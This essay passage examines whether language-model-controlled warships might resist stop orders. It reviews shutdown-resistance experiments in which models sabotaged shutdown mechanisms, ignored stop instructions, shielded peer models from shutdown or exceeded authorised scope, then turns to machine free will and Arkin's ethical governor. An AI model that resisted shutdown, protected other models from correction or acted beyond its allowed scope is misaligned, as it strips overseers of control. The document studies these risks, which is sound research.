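In a conventional program, a line that halts the ship when a stop signal arrives has the same effect whatever else the ship is doing. A language model receives an order to stop as text, along with its standing instructions, its task and the results of its earlier commands. It uses all of this to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same order can therefore lead to a stop in one run and not in the next.

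A toy formula shows what this means for an order:

chance of carrying on = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ)

Here *e* is about 2.718, and *s* is the pull of the task minus the pull of the instruction to stop. Suppose the task's pull is 2.5. With no instruction to stop, *s* is 2.5 and the model carries on 92% of the time. A mild instruction with a pull of 1.5 lowers that to 73%, and an emphatic one with a pull of 6.5 lowers it to 2%. If a later message makes the task urgent and adds 3 to its pull, the model carries on 27% of the time despite the emphatic instruction. A real model contains no single number like *s*. The formula only illustrates how an instruction can make stopping more likely without guaranteeing it, and why the instruction's effect can depend on everything else in the text.

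### The maths problems and the robot dog

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran the largest experiment on shutdown resistance, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model had to solve a short series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the machine down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer later problems.

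Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's request included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the instruction made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

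A company that builds a product on a language model can put its own instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the user's request. Schlatter and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction in the system prompt than in the user's request. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. On a ship, standing orders, such as an order to obey any recall, would naturally go in the system prompt, while the mission order would arrive as a request.

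Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* extended the test to a physical robot. A language model controlled a robot dog on patrol, seeing through its camera and sending it movement commands. Pressing a large red button in the room would shut the dog down at its next action. In 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model saw a person press the button and then acted to prevent the shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this resistance less frequent in simulation but did not eliminate it.

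Three cases of resistance in 10 trials are compatible with an underlying rate from about 7% to 65%, so the two rates don't show that the physical robot was safer. The demonstration does show that a model controlling a real robot on patrol can resist shutdown. The model could resist only because the setup let it affect the shutdown software, which a designer could have prevented.

### Did the models misunderstand their instructions?

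A model in the maths experiment was told to finish the problems and to let the machine shut down, and it could not do both. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 report by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, argues that this conflict caused the resistance. The researchers built a similar environment, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in it, and read the reasoning it produced before acting. Whenever Gemini was told to allow shutdown and did not comply at once, its reasoning mentioned finding a way to complete the task or save its progress.

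They then changed the instructions and ran 1,000 trials of each version:

| What the researchers told the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message might come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
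| Nothing in advance, and the shutdown order comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The last two rows matter most because a model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more when it faced replacement, and should have resisted even with no work left to do. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in 500 trials of each of the last three versions.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any action except immediate compliance as a failure, including harmless ones such as trying to hand in answers early. The 7% in the first row is therefore the rate of immediate compliance, and the other 93% was not all sabotage. The third version set the priority and also explained how to comply, because the model had sometimes done nothing, apparently thinking that was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the explanation.

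The DeepMind researchers found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than their own, and took this as more evidence of how sensitive the models are to wording. They did not rule out that the models have a mild preference for self-preservation, but thought the environment was too noisy to measure one. They also took the original finding seriously as a risk of accidents, since no user can be sure that an instruction covers every situation a model will encounter.

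A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated both experiments on a small scale with o4-mini. With the shutdown instruction in the system prompt, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 trials, compared with Palisade's 23.4%. With a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 22%, so the two results are close. With instructions modelled on DeepMind's, the model did not resist in any of another 100 trials.

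Thorstad finds the high rates of resistance without a shutdown instruction unsurprising, since the researchers had told the models to finish a task and gave no sign that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He gives four reasons not to conclude that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe. The experiment involved no serious harm, it covered only one task, clearer instructions weakened the effect, and the problem lay largely with one model, Grok 4. The last reason holds better for instructions in the user's request than for those in the system prompt, where o4-mini still resisted in almost a quarter of Palisade's trials.

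### What each explanation predicts

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post accepted its data but rejected its explanation. The commenter argued that the model follows the reasoning theorists had worried about: a shutdown would prevent the task, so the shutdown should not happen. A clear instruction overrides this reasoning in a single case, the commenter said, but nobody can write one for every harmful shortcut in advance, and training on longer tasks will probably strengthen the reasoning. One of the post's authors replied that the results fit a narrow version of this explanation, in which the model protects only its current task, but that he saw no evidence in them of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

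The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | When resistance should occur | Effect of a clear order to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to survive | Even with no task left, and more often if the shutdown is permanent | Some resistance remains |
| Unclear priorities | When stopping conflicts with a task | Resistance disappears |
| Reasoning that a shutdown would prevent the task | In any situation where the model draws that conclusion | Resistance disappears there but returns in cases the order did not foresee |
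| Habit of getting past obstacles | At any obstacle to a task, including ones unrelated to shutdown | Depends on how strong the habit is |

DeepMind's results are strong evidence against a strong drive to survive in those three models. The results can't distinguish the second explanation from the third, because under either one the models would comply fully once the order was clear. The fourth explanation is consistent with the reward hacking described earlier, in which models took shortcuts that had nothing to do with being switched off.

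Some results don't fit any of the four well. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a working paper from two University of California campuses in which seven models had to complete a task that would cause another model to be shut down. All seven acted to preserve the other model. *AI Wants the Right to Self-Defence*, a Bulgarian news report from Actualno, describes a similar test by researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford, in which agents tried to prevent a partner system's shutdown in 38.3% of cases. They did so more often when more agents took part and when the shutdown seemed more final.

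In the Californian test, finishing the task would have led to the shutdown, so a tendency to finish tasks can't explain the resistance. The researchers suggest that the models may reproduce a pattern from human writing, in which people protect each other. That is plausible for systems whose training begins with predicting human text, and it would be another disposition that nobody wrote into the models. Models might therefore still have reasons to resist even if their task didn't conflict with their own shutdown.

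### Models from 2026

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a study co-written by Thornley, tested seven newer models more broadly. It took recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks and inserted an order to stop at one of ten positions. The six kinds of order ranged from a plain request to stop to a notice that the task had been cancelled. With 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, there were 63,000 trials in total.

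A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the order's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The check is useful because a "terminate immediately" message that arrives while the model is working could be an operator's order or an attacker's forgery. Across all the models, 0.8% of responses failed to comply in one collection, 1.4% in another and 3.6% in the third.

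The researchers also ran the orders without any signature check, and in a separate test planted fake orders in files that the models read during their work. For the fake orders, stopping was the mistake. In the collection with the highest overall rate, Terminal-Bench 2, the results were:

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a fake order |
|---|---|---|---|
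| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check who sent an order, the models that obeyed real orders most reliably also tended to obey fake ones. A warship without such a check would either ignore some genuine recalls or let an enemy recall it with a forged message. Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of trials without the check and in none with it, so doubt about who had sent the order probably explains much of its behaviour.

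Doubt about whether an order is genuine does not explain every failure. In the collection of real developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures, or roughly 180 of 21,000 responses, came after the model had asked for the check and learned that the order was genuine. Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of the plainest orders there, which told it to stop and not continue with the task. Such an order seems to need no further clarification of priorities. However, 18.5% of the failures that the researchers could label by reason were only formal, in that the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

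The notice of cancellation produced the fewest failures in all three collections, as the explanations based on the task predict, because nothing is left to finish once the requesting team has cancelled the work. The models' stated reasons partly support these explanations. In the developers' sessions, models said the task took priority in about a quarter of the labelled failures and claimed the work was nearly done in another 8%. In Terminal-Bench 2, however, the most common reason was that the order looked suspicious. A separate model assigned these labels, and Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason does not establish a model's motive. Whether any such behaviour would show that a model has a will is a separate question.

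The lower rates do not prove that newer models are safer than those in the maths experiment. Schlatter and colleagues gave models a shutdown mechanism they could interfere with, while Biyani and colleagues asked for a decision and blocked any commands that followed. A model that prevented its operators from ever sending the order would have had a perfect score on the newer test. That test also covers only goals in the model's instructions, not goals it might have picked up in training.

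*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) grades how models reply, after further training, when a user tells them they will be switched off. The grading model must judge what a reply is meant to achieve and ignore its tone, so a polite attempt to delay the shutdown counts as resistance but a sentimental goodbye does not. This test measures what a model writes, and a model that objects in words may still stop.

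A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In DeepMind's experiment, 89% of Gemini's failures after an advance warning included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A model that treats the message as a puzzle may resist a shutdown it would accept in real use, or accept one it would otherwise resist. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The estimates averaged 0.79 for the developers' sessions with the shutdown exchange included, 0.81 for real transcripts, and 0.95 or more for the two artificial collections. The developers' sessions are therefore probably a better guide to ordinary use than the artificial collections.

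AI systems have also exceeded their bounds outside shutdown experiments. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had exceeded their authorised scope during tests, and OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did not reliably stay within scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. According to Rogelberg, it found 698 cases in which a system went against its user's intentions or acted deceptively or covertly. That is about 0.4%, but this reflects everyday use only if the transcripts are typical.

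### Language models aboard naval vessels

None of this evidence comes from a warship, and the published accounts of uncrewed naval vessels do not describe a language model commanding one. The Maritime Executive mentions no language model aboard Seahawk, and the MOOS-IvP software chooses courses without one.

The US Navy uses language models for work around its ships. *GenAI at Sea for Naval Surface Forces* (Fox, 2026) presents pilot projects that include an assistant for maintaining a ship's radar and a project that collects data aboard crewed warships to train uncrewed vessels. *Navy Lieutenant Recognized for Innovative AI Maintenance Tool 'LOOKOUT AI'* (Mercer, 2026) describes a tool that ranks a ship's maintenance jobs by urgency. If such a tool fails to follow an instruction, a sailor gets a bad list, but the ship's movement is unaffected.

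The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports on a Navy strategy, already in force, that calls for language models and AI agents aboard warships that can work when an enemy cuts communications. The strategy accepts that such systems may not do exactly what people want, and ranks that risk below the risk of adopting them too slowly. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, Babick agrees that shipboard AI has to run without a network, but wants it to assist trained sailors rather than replace their judgment. Running without a network also makes AI harder to control, because a model that can keep working without a connection can also keep working when its operators are trying to stop it.

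The role that brings language models closest to uncrewed vessels is translating orders. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that would let any service member direct groups of uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats in plain English, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026). Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that OpenAI's part would be limited to turning spoken commands into digital instructions, and that its model would not operate the drones or their weapons (*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026). The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that several defence officials wanted to confine generative AI to translating commands.

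A model that translates orders into digital instructions has far less opportunity to resist than the agents in the experiments. It could still give the wrong coordinates for "hold position until relieved" or turn a recall into a request to finish the current leg first. An officer could catch such errors by reading the instruction before it is sent, which takes time but doesn't require understanding the model's motives.

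Civilian researchers have given models a larger part in steering. In *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (Buchholz and Carlucho, 2026), a language model chooses what a surface or underwater vehicle should do, and a separate model of the vehicle's physics works out how long each action should last. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), researchers used a real vessel in a harbour to test a model that interprets camera images. The model can respond to things that ordinary collision-avoidance software misses, such as a flag that means divers are in the water. When something unusual happens, the system alerts an operator ashore. Until the operator takes over, the model may hold position or choose one short manoeuvre from a list that other software has limited to open water, but it cannot change the voyage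 plan.

The shutdown experiments would apply most directly to a vessel whose recall order had to pass through a language model. If that model failed to comply with 0.3% of recalls, the rate measured for GPT-5.6 Sol in Terminal-Bench 2, a fleet of 30 vessels that each received one recall a week would have about five failures a year. Even a perfect score in 1,000 trials can't rule out that rate with 95% confidence. The true rate at sea could be much higher or lower, since the 0.3% figure comes from programming tasks. On the vessel that Christensen and colleagues used, the operator's joystick overrides the model directly, so the operator can take control regardless of how the model responds to an order.

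## Whether a machine could have a will of its own

Philosophers disagree about what would make a warship's departure from its mission the ship's own choice. Ruling out malfunctions and miscalculations would not be enough to show that it was. Similarly, counting how often a model ignores an order to stop does not show whether it ever chose to ignore one.

Three invented ships make the disagreement easier to follow. Each is ordered to hold a position but leaves it. The rule ship turns away from any vessel that comes within 150 metres, without comparing other courses, so it leaves when a fishing boat drifts too close. The score ship earns a point for every vessel it identifies, and it leaves because it predicts 40 points for staying and 65 for moving to a busier strait. A trained language model commands the reasoning ship. It writes in the ship's log that a ferry is sinking twelve miles away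 and that the passengers matter more than the patrol, then leaves for the ferry.

### The power to do otherwise

The best-known argument for the sceptical position comes from the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen. It starts from determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. In his example, a judge can stop an execution by raising his hand. He deliberates calmly, decides against it and keeps his hand down. The argument runs roughly as follows:

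1. If determinism is true, the state of the world before the judge's birth and the laws of nature together guarantee that his hand stays down.
2. He could have raised it only if he could have made that past state or those laws different.
3. He could have done neither.
4. Therefore he could not have raised his hand.

On a ship, the code, trained weights and sensor readings take the place of the distant past. *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots* (Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, 2015) starts from the same worry, that a robot's programming and surroundings presumably fix everything it does. Engineers can check this for a ship, though nobody can for a judge. If they logged enough data, they can restore the ship's memory, replay the sensor readings and watch the software order the same departure again.

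Adding randomness doesn't help. Suppose the reasoning ship's model gives leaving a probability of 30%, and the software draws a random number to decide. In 100 reruns with fresh draws, the ship leaves about 30 times. Every run is identical up to the draw, so nothing about the ship explains why it left in one and stayed in another. The draw has made the departure less predictable without making it any more the ship's own. (Most software also computes its "random" numbers by a fixed formula from a starting number, so the same starting number produces the same departure.)

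The argument is hard to fault if "could have" means "could have, given the same past and the same laws of nature", but it then applies to a sailor as much as to a ship. Some sceptics accept this and conclude that nobody has free will, in which case something else must distinguish a deserter from a runaway ship. Others believe that people make undetermined choices of a special kind. They need to explain what makes an undetermined event a choice, and why a machine couldn't have that feature.

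### Kant and the Pentagon on autonomy

For the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, a will is autonomous when it gives itself the law it obeys. A person is autonomous in this sense if she keeps a promise because she sees that anyone in her place should keep it, rather than only from fear of punishment. Kant rejected the view that an action is free simply because its causes are inside the agent. In 1788 he compared that kind of freedom to the freedom of a turnspit, a kitchen device that turns roasting meat by itself once somebody has wound it up. The comparison also fits a route planner, which calculates a route by itself once somebody has set the destination.

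In *A Neurophilosophy of Autonomous Weapons and Warfare*, Al-Rodhan contrasts Kant's idea of autonomy with the military one in a 2012 Pentagon directive. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition concerns only how much a human operator does, so a weapon could satisfy it by working through a list of target types that a programmer had typed in.

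A defender of machines might reply that people also get their principles from others, such as parents and teachers, much as the reasoning ship got its concern for passengers from training. On Kant's view, where a principle came from does not matter if the agent now holds to the principle because it recognises it as valid for everyone. Engineers could look for signs of such recognition, for instance by checking whether the ship would also help an enemy's ferry, but a trained habit could produce the same behaviour. Kant placed freedom outside the world of causes that we can observe, so on his account no experiment could confirm that a ship or a human sailor has it.

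### Beliefs, desires and open options

Compatibilists reject Samuel's choice between believing in magic and believing that the human will is an illusion. They hold that an agent can act freely even if its actions are fully caused. The philosopher Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024) cites a survey in which almost 60% of philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. On the simplest version of the view, saying that a sailor could have stayed means that he would have stayed if he had chosen to. Sceptics ask whether he could have chosen to, so later compatibilists have tried to say more about what choosing is.

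The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of explaining what a machine does. An engineer can explain a ship's turn by the voltages in its circuits or by the purpose of a routine. The third way, which Dennett called the intentional stance, is to suppose that the ship has beliefs and desires and work out what it would be sensible for it to do. In a passage that List quotes, Dennett counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system, and he requires no further fact about what is inside it. He answered the objection that a computer is only a mechanism by pointing out that a person consists of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each of them also a mindless mechanism.

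John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named the field of artificial intelligence, wanted an account of free will that engineers could implement. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002), an agent has several possible actions and chooses the one whose consequences it apparently prefers. The choice is deterministic, but the agent uses a nondeterministic theory to generate its options. In the same way, the score ship's model of the sea predicts 40 points if the ship holds and 65 if it moves, but doesn't predict which it will do, because the ship has not yet finished that calculation. McCarthy attributed the feeling of free will to this arrangement and to the agent's ability to inspect the stage at which it has identified its options.

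McCarthy had argued in an earlier essay that free will comes in degrees and does not require a very complex system. By this standard, a chess program has a little free will. He distinguished having choices from being conscious of them, which requires more structure. He did not try to console people distressed by determinism. Many people will find his standard too low, but he was asking what would make robots more useful, not whom to blame.

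### List's three conditions

List gives the most explicit test. He proposes that a system has free will if it meets three conditions, which he takes to be jointly necessary and sufficient, perhaps with some fine-tuning:

- Intentional agency: it can act in a goal-directed manner, based on states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has different courses of action that it could take.
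- Causal control: those beliefs, desires and similar states are the difference-making causes of its actions.

A state makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. Engineers could test this for the reasoning ship in simulation. Suppose they run 100 voyages in which the ship receives a report of the sinking ferry, with varied wording and positions, and 100 without the report. If the ship leaves in 94 of the first group and 3 of the second, its belief about the ferry probably controls its departure. If it leaves in 94 of the first and 91 of the second, that belief has little effect on whether it leaves, even if the ship's log records the ferry as the reason.

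The second condition is the hardest to square with determinism. Dennett sometimes dropped it, citing Martin Luther, who reportedly told the Church "I can do no other" and yet seems to have acted freely. List answers that Luther could have recanted, but not without abandoning his values. He keeps the condition by distinguishing between levels of description. Suppose two exact states of a ship's memory both count as "on station, distress call received", and one leads to staying and the other to leaving. Someone who knows the exact state knows what will happen next. But described in terms of the ship's beliefs and goals, the two are the same state, and both outcomes are possible from it. List argues that choice belongs to the level of beliefs and goals.

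A sceptic can object that a spinning coin also has two open outcomes if one ignores the details, and nobody thinks it chooses. List's other two conditions exclude the coin because it has no goals, but they don't address the complaint that the outcomes are open only because the description leaves out details. The two sides disagree about which level of description "could have" refers to, and no test of the ship would settle that.

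List also has to keep his conditions from covering thermostats, since one could describe a thermostat as "believing" that a room is cold and "wanting" it warmer. In his first version, from late 2024, a system qualifies only if it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view it as an agent that chooses. By March 2025 he required good explanatory reasons to view it that way, and he kept that wording in the August version (List 2025). He still excludes the thermostat and the chess computer, because a simpler explanation without agency works just as well.

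The score ship resembles the chess computer, since its sums explain its course completely. But List concedes in a footnote that an explanation that has to mention the objective may not have eliminated choice, so the score ship is a borderline case. The reasoning ship has a better claim, because nobody could trace its behaviour through billions of trained numbers. Critics say that language models only produce statistically likely text and have no stable beliefs. List replies, following the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that this is largely an empirical matter, since an accurate internal map of the world could help a model predict text. He cites an experiment by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that encode positions in space and time.

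Another objection is that such systems act only when someone prompts them. List compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds flexibly to threats that nobody defined in advance. An uncrewed warship on patrol would do much the same job.

### A claim that some agents already qualify

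The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela thinks some systems meet these conditions. In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), he examines agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and a way to act. He asks whether they have "functional free will", meaning that an observer has to assume free will to make sense of what they do. ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* explains that the term sets aside whether anyone is truly free. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela found that the two agents he studied had goal-directed agency, genuine choices and control over their actions.

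One of the two, Voyager, plays the game Minecraft. It proposes tasks for itself, writes short programs to carry them out and keeps the ones that work. The other, a drone called Spitenik, is fictional, so it can illustrate what the conditions would mean for a weapon, but it isn't evidence that any existing weapon meets them.

Martela argues that the only viable way to explain both agents is to suppose that they have goals and face alternatives. This seems too strong for Voyager. Its developers wrote its general aim, to discover as many different things as possible, into the language model's instructions, and anyone can read the programs it saves, so much of its behaviour can be explained by its design. Assuming that Voyager has goals is still the quickest way to predict what it will do next, which would satisfy List's later wording better than his earlier one.

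*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a critique from the philosophy of science department at Sharif University in Tehran, objects that List has confused free will with functional autonomy. It cites studies in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they took the robots to be conscious, and in which emotions such as guilt and pride influenced the judgement. List treats consciousness as neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. Popular opinion can't settle a philosophical question alone, but the finding counts against List because he defends his conditions partly by their fit with common sense. Bello and colleagues cite work more favourable to List, by the psychologist Andrew Monroe, in which people judged how free a choice was by whether it was intentional, matched the person's desires and was free of constraints.

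### Wanting to want something

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a more demanding test in 1971. Many animals have desires, but people also have second-order desires, or desires about their own desires. Frankfurt's example is a drug addict who craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts against his own will. Another addict has the same craving but is what Frankfurt called a wanton, a creature that doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

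The score ship is a wanton. It judges its objective only by that same objective, so it has no standpoint from which it could regret wanting points the way the unwilling addict regrets his craving. If it could edit its objective, it might refuse to, like the book-loving agent that would not agree to burn books. That refusal would look like a desire about a desire, but it would follow from the desire for points alone.

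The reasoning ship can easily write in its log that it wants to be the kind of ship that saves people, but that statement alone would not pass Frankfurt's test. If training had also left the ship with a strong tendency to finish its patrol, its preference for rescue would have to be able to hold that tendency in check.

### Robots that act against their own judgement

Akrasia, or weakness of will, is the failure to do what one believes one should. Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues (2014), in *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, argue that only persons can suffer from the full condition, because it takes conscious experience, which they believe robots can't have. But they think that a badly engineered robot could have an "intellectual" version. Their example is a robot that knows it ought not to execute prisoners in revenge, desires to refrain, and does it anyway. Bringsjord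 and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, reproduce the definition, which has eight conditions:

1. The agent believes it ought to do a certain action.
2. It desires to do another, forbidden action.
3. Doing the forbidden action rules out the obligatory one.
4. The agent knows this.
5. When it acts, its desire overrides its belief about what it ought to do.
6. It does the forbidden action.
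7. It does so because of the desire.
8. Later, it believes it should have done the obligatory action instead.

The paper that gives the definition calls the fifth condition "humbling" because it treats overriding as purely mechanical, without the surge of feeling people have when they give in.

A ship could meet all eight if one part of its software worked out duties and another part steered. Suppose the first part concludes that the ship must stay beside a damaged ferry, but the second gives that duty a weight of 2 and saving fuel a weight of 3, so the ship leaves. When the first part next reviews the voyage, it records that the ship should have stayed. The ship has acted against its own judgement in a fairly literal sense, but the cause is two weights that an engineer could change in a minute. Neither the rule ship nor the score ship could do this, because neither represents a duty that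 its steering might violate.

Bello and colleagues examined another way an agent's action might not be its own. They simulated a robot infected with a virus that made it attack a wounded comrade whenever it formed the intention to help him. In the first run, the robot could not stop itself. In the second, it checked whether the action it saw itself performing matched one of its intentions, found that it didn't, and shut itself down. The simulation assumed that the robot perceived everything that happened, and the virus left the checking mechanism alone, whereas a careful attacker would tamper with it. A simple program that compares a ship's planned course with its actual one would also catch some hijackings, and few people would call that self-consciousness. But the experiment does distinguish a departure that comes from the ship's own goals from one that an intruder has forced on it.

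### The three ships compared

| Test | Rule ship | Score ship | Reasoning ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could have stayed with the past and the laws unchanged (van Inwagen) | No | No | No, except by a random draw |
| Gives itself the law it follows (Kant) | No | No | Unknown |
| Predictable from beliefs and desires (Dennett) | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Compares options that its own model leaves open (McCarthy) | No | Yes | Probably |
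| Best explained as an agent in control of its choices (List, Martela) | No | Borderline | Yes, if the ferry made the difference |
| Wants certain desires to move it (Frankfurt) | No | No | Unknown |
| Could act against its own judgement (Bringsjord) | No | No | Yes, if badly built |

Passing the last test, unlike the others, is a defect. The table includes it because a system can act against its own judgement only if it has one. The table has no column for a real warship, but a boat running MOOS-IvP would be most like the score ship.

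A navy that loses one of these ships has lost it whether or not the ship had free will. Free will also would not let a ship escape its program, because its code and trained weights would still produce every decision, as a sailor's brain produces his. List distinguishes free will from moral responsibility, which he thinks also requires a capacity for moral thought, so a ship could meet his three conditions without being morally responsible for what it did.

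The dispute matters more for how to get the ship back. List observes that giving people information and motives usually changes their behaviour more effectively than acting directly on their brains, and the three ships likewise differ in what would bring them back. To recover the rule ship, someone has to move the fishing boat or change the rule. The score ship returns if its operators make the ordered position worth more than 65 points. The reasoning ship might turn round if told that a lifeboat has picked up the passengers. An enemy who understood this could also lure it away with a false report of a sinking ferry.

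## Whether a warship should be able to refuse an order

The departures described so far were side effects of rules, scores or training. A navy could also deliberately build a ship to refuse certain orders. If a commander told such a ship to sink a lifeboat and it held its fire, it would disobey the order but do what its code required and its designers intended.

### A duty written for people

Navies already expect sailors to refuse some orders. In June 1918 the German submarine U-86 torpedoed the Canadian hospital ship *Llandovery Castle* and then fired on the survivors' lifeboats. A German court convicted two of the submarine's officers in 1921. Their captain had given the order, but the court held that anyone would have known it was illegal to kill people in lifeboats. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order.

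The duty to refuse an order is narrow. Under American military law, service members must presume that an order is lawful, and they disobey at their own risk. The presumption does not apply when an order plainly requires a crime. A sailor who merely has doubts may question the order but will usually have to carry it out.

An uncrewed ship has nobody aboard who can refuse an unlawful order. The ship can't fully take on an officer's duty to refuse, because a court can punish an officer who fails in that duty but can't punish a ship. It could still serve the duty's purpose, which is to provide a final check between the order and the shot. A torpedo doesn't need its own check, because the crew that launches it bears the duty and it runs for only a few minutes after someone has examined the target. An uncrewed ship might act on an order days after the commander gave it, in circumstances the commander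 can't see. The longer that delay, the stronger the case for a check aboard.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who proposed armed machines with something like guilt, also designed such a check. Course slides from Tufts University quote a 2007 US Army request for proposals that Arkin cited. The request left the final decision to engage a target to a human operator, but also asked researchers to consider fully autonomous engagement.

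Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe a component that stands between the software that plans an attack and the weapon. It works roughly as follows:

1. The planning software proposes a lethal action, which may come from a commander's order.
2. The governor collects the evidence about the target, its surroundings and the mission.
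3. It compares the proposal with constraints that people have drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Some constraints forbid an action and others require one. The governor lets the robot fire only if a constraint requires the attack and none forbids it.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon and aiming point that keep this harm acceptable for the military value of the target.
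5. If a constraint fails or no acceptable option exists, it vetoes the attack. It notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan, and tells the operator which constraint the attack might violate.
6. The operator can override the veto and take responsibility for the attack.

Each constraint has a logical form for the computer and a description in words for people. On the invented warship, one might be:

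lifeboat(*target*) → forbidden(fire at *target*)

Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that an override would send a message to military lawyers for later review. He hoped this would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks.

Arkin and colleagues built a prototype and demonstrated it in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor stopped it from firing because a constraint protected the site. This shows that the logic works when the software has the right facts. The software can get a cemetery's location from a map, but a ship would need some other way to recognize that a boat's crew is trying to surrender.

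Arkin did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design, according to Hyman. He later told Robohub that his group had developed a version for health care. He claimed that a robot could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, but never that it could be perfectly ethical.

### What a refusal could protect

Suppose a commander orders the ship at midnight to attack a supply vessel at dawn, and the communications link fails at two o'clock. By dawn the vessel is on fire and its crew is in the water. The commander would cancel the attack if she knew this, but with the link down she can neither see what has happened nor reach the ship. If the ship holds its fire, it disobeys her order but does what she would now want.

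An uncrewed ship can also wait longer before firing. A frightened sailor may fire at an approaching boat because his own life is at stake. If nobody is aboard, designers can let the ship risk destruction while it checks whether the boat is carrying fishermen.

The other argument for refusal is that it could hinder commanders who intend a crime. A massacre has usually needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or report it. An officer with a hundred armed boats under software control would need far fewer people. A built-in refusal would restore part of this check, provided the officer can't disable it. Arkin's override weakens the check, because notifying military lawyers deters only an officer who fears them. Designers could require a second person to approve each override, or prevent commanders at sea from editing the constraints. Neither measure would stop a government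 whose whole chain of command wants the crime, because the government also controls the engineers.

### How a refusal could go wrong

A ship whose governor mistakes floating debris for survivors may hold its fire while an enemy vessel gets away or attacks.

An enemy could deliberately cause this mistake. The laws of war are public, so an enemy knows which people and ships the constraints are likely to protect. A raider could broadcast a hospital ship's identification signals or surround itself with dummies in life jackets. Pretending to have protected status in order to attack is a war crime, but some enemies will do it anyway.

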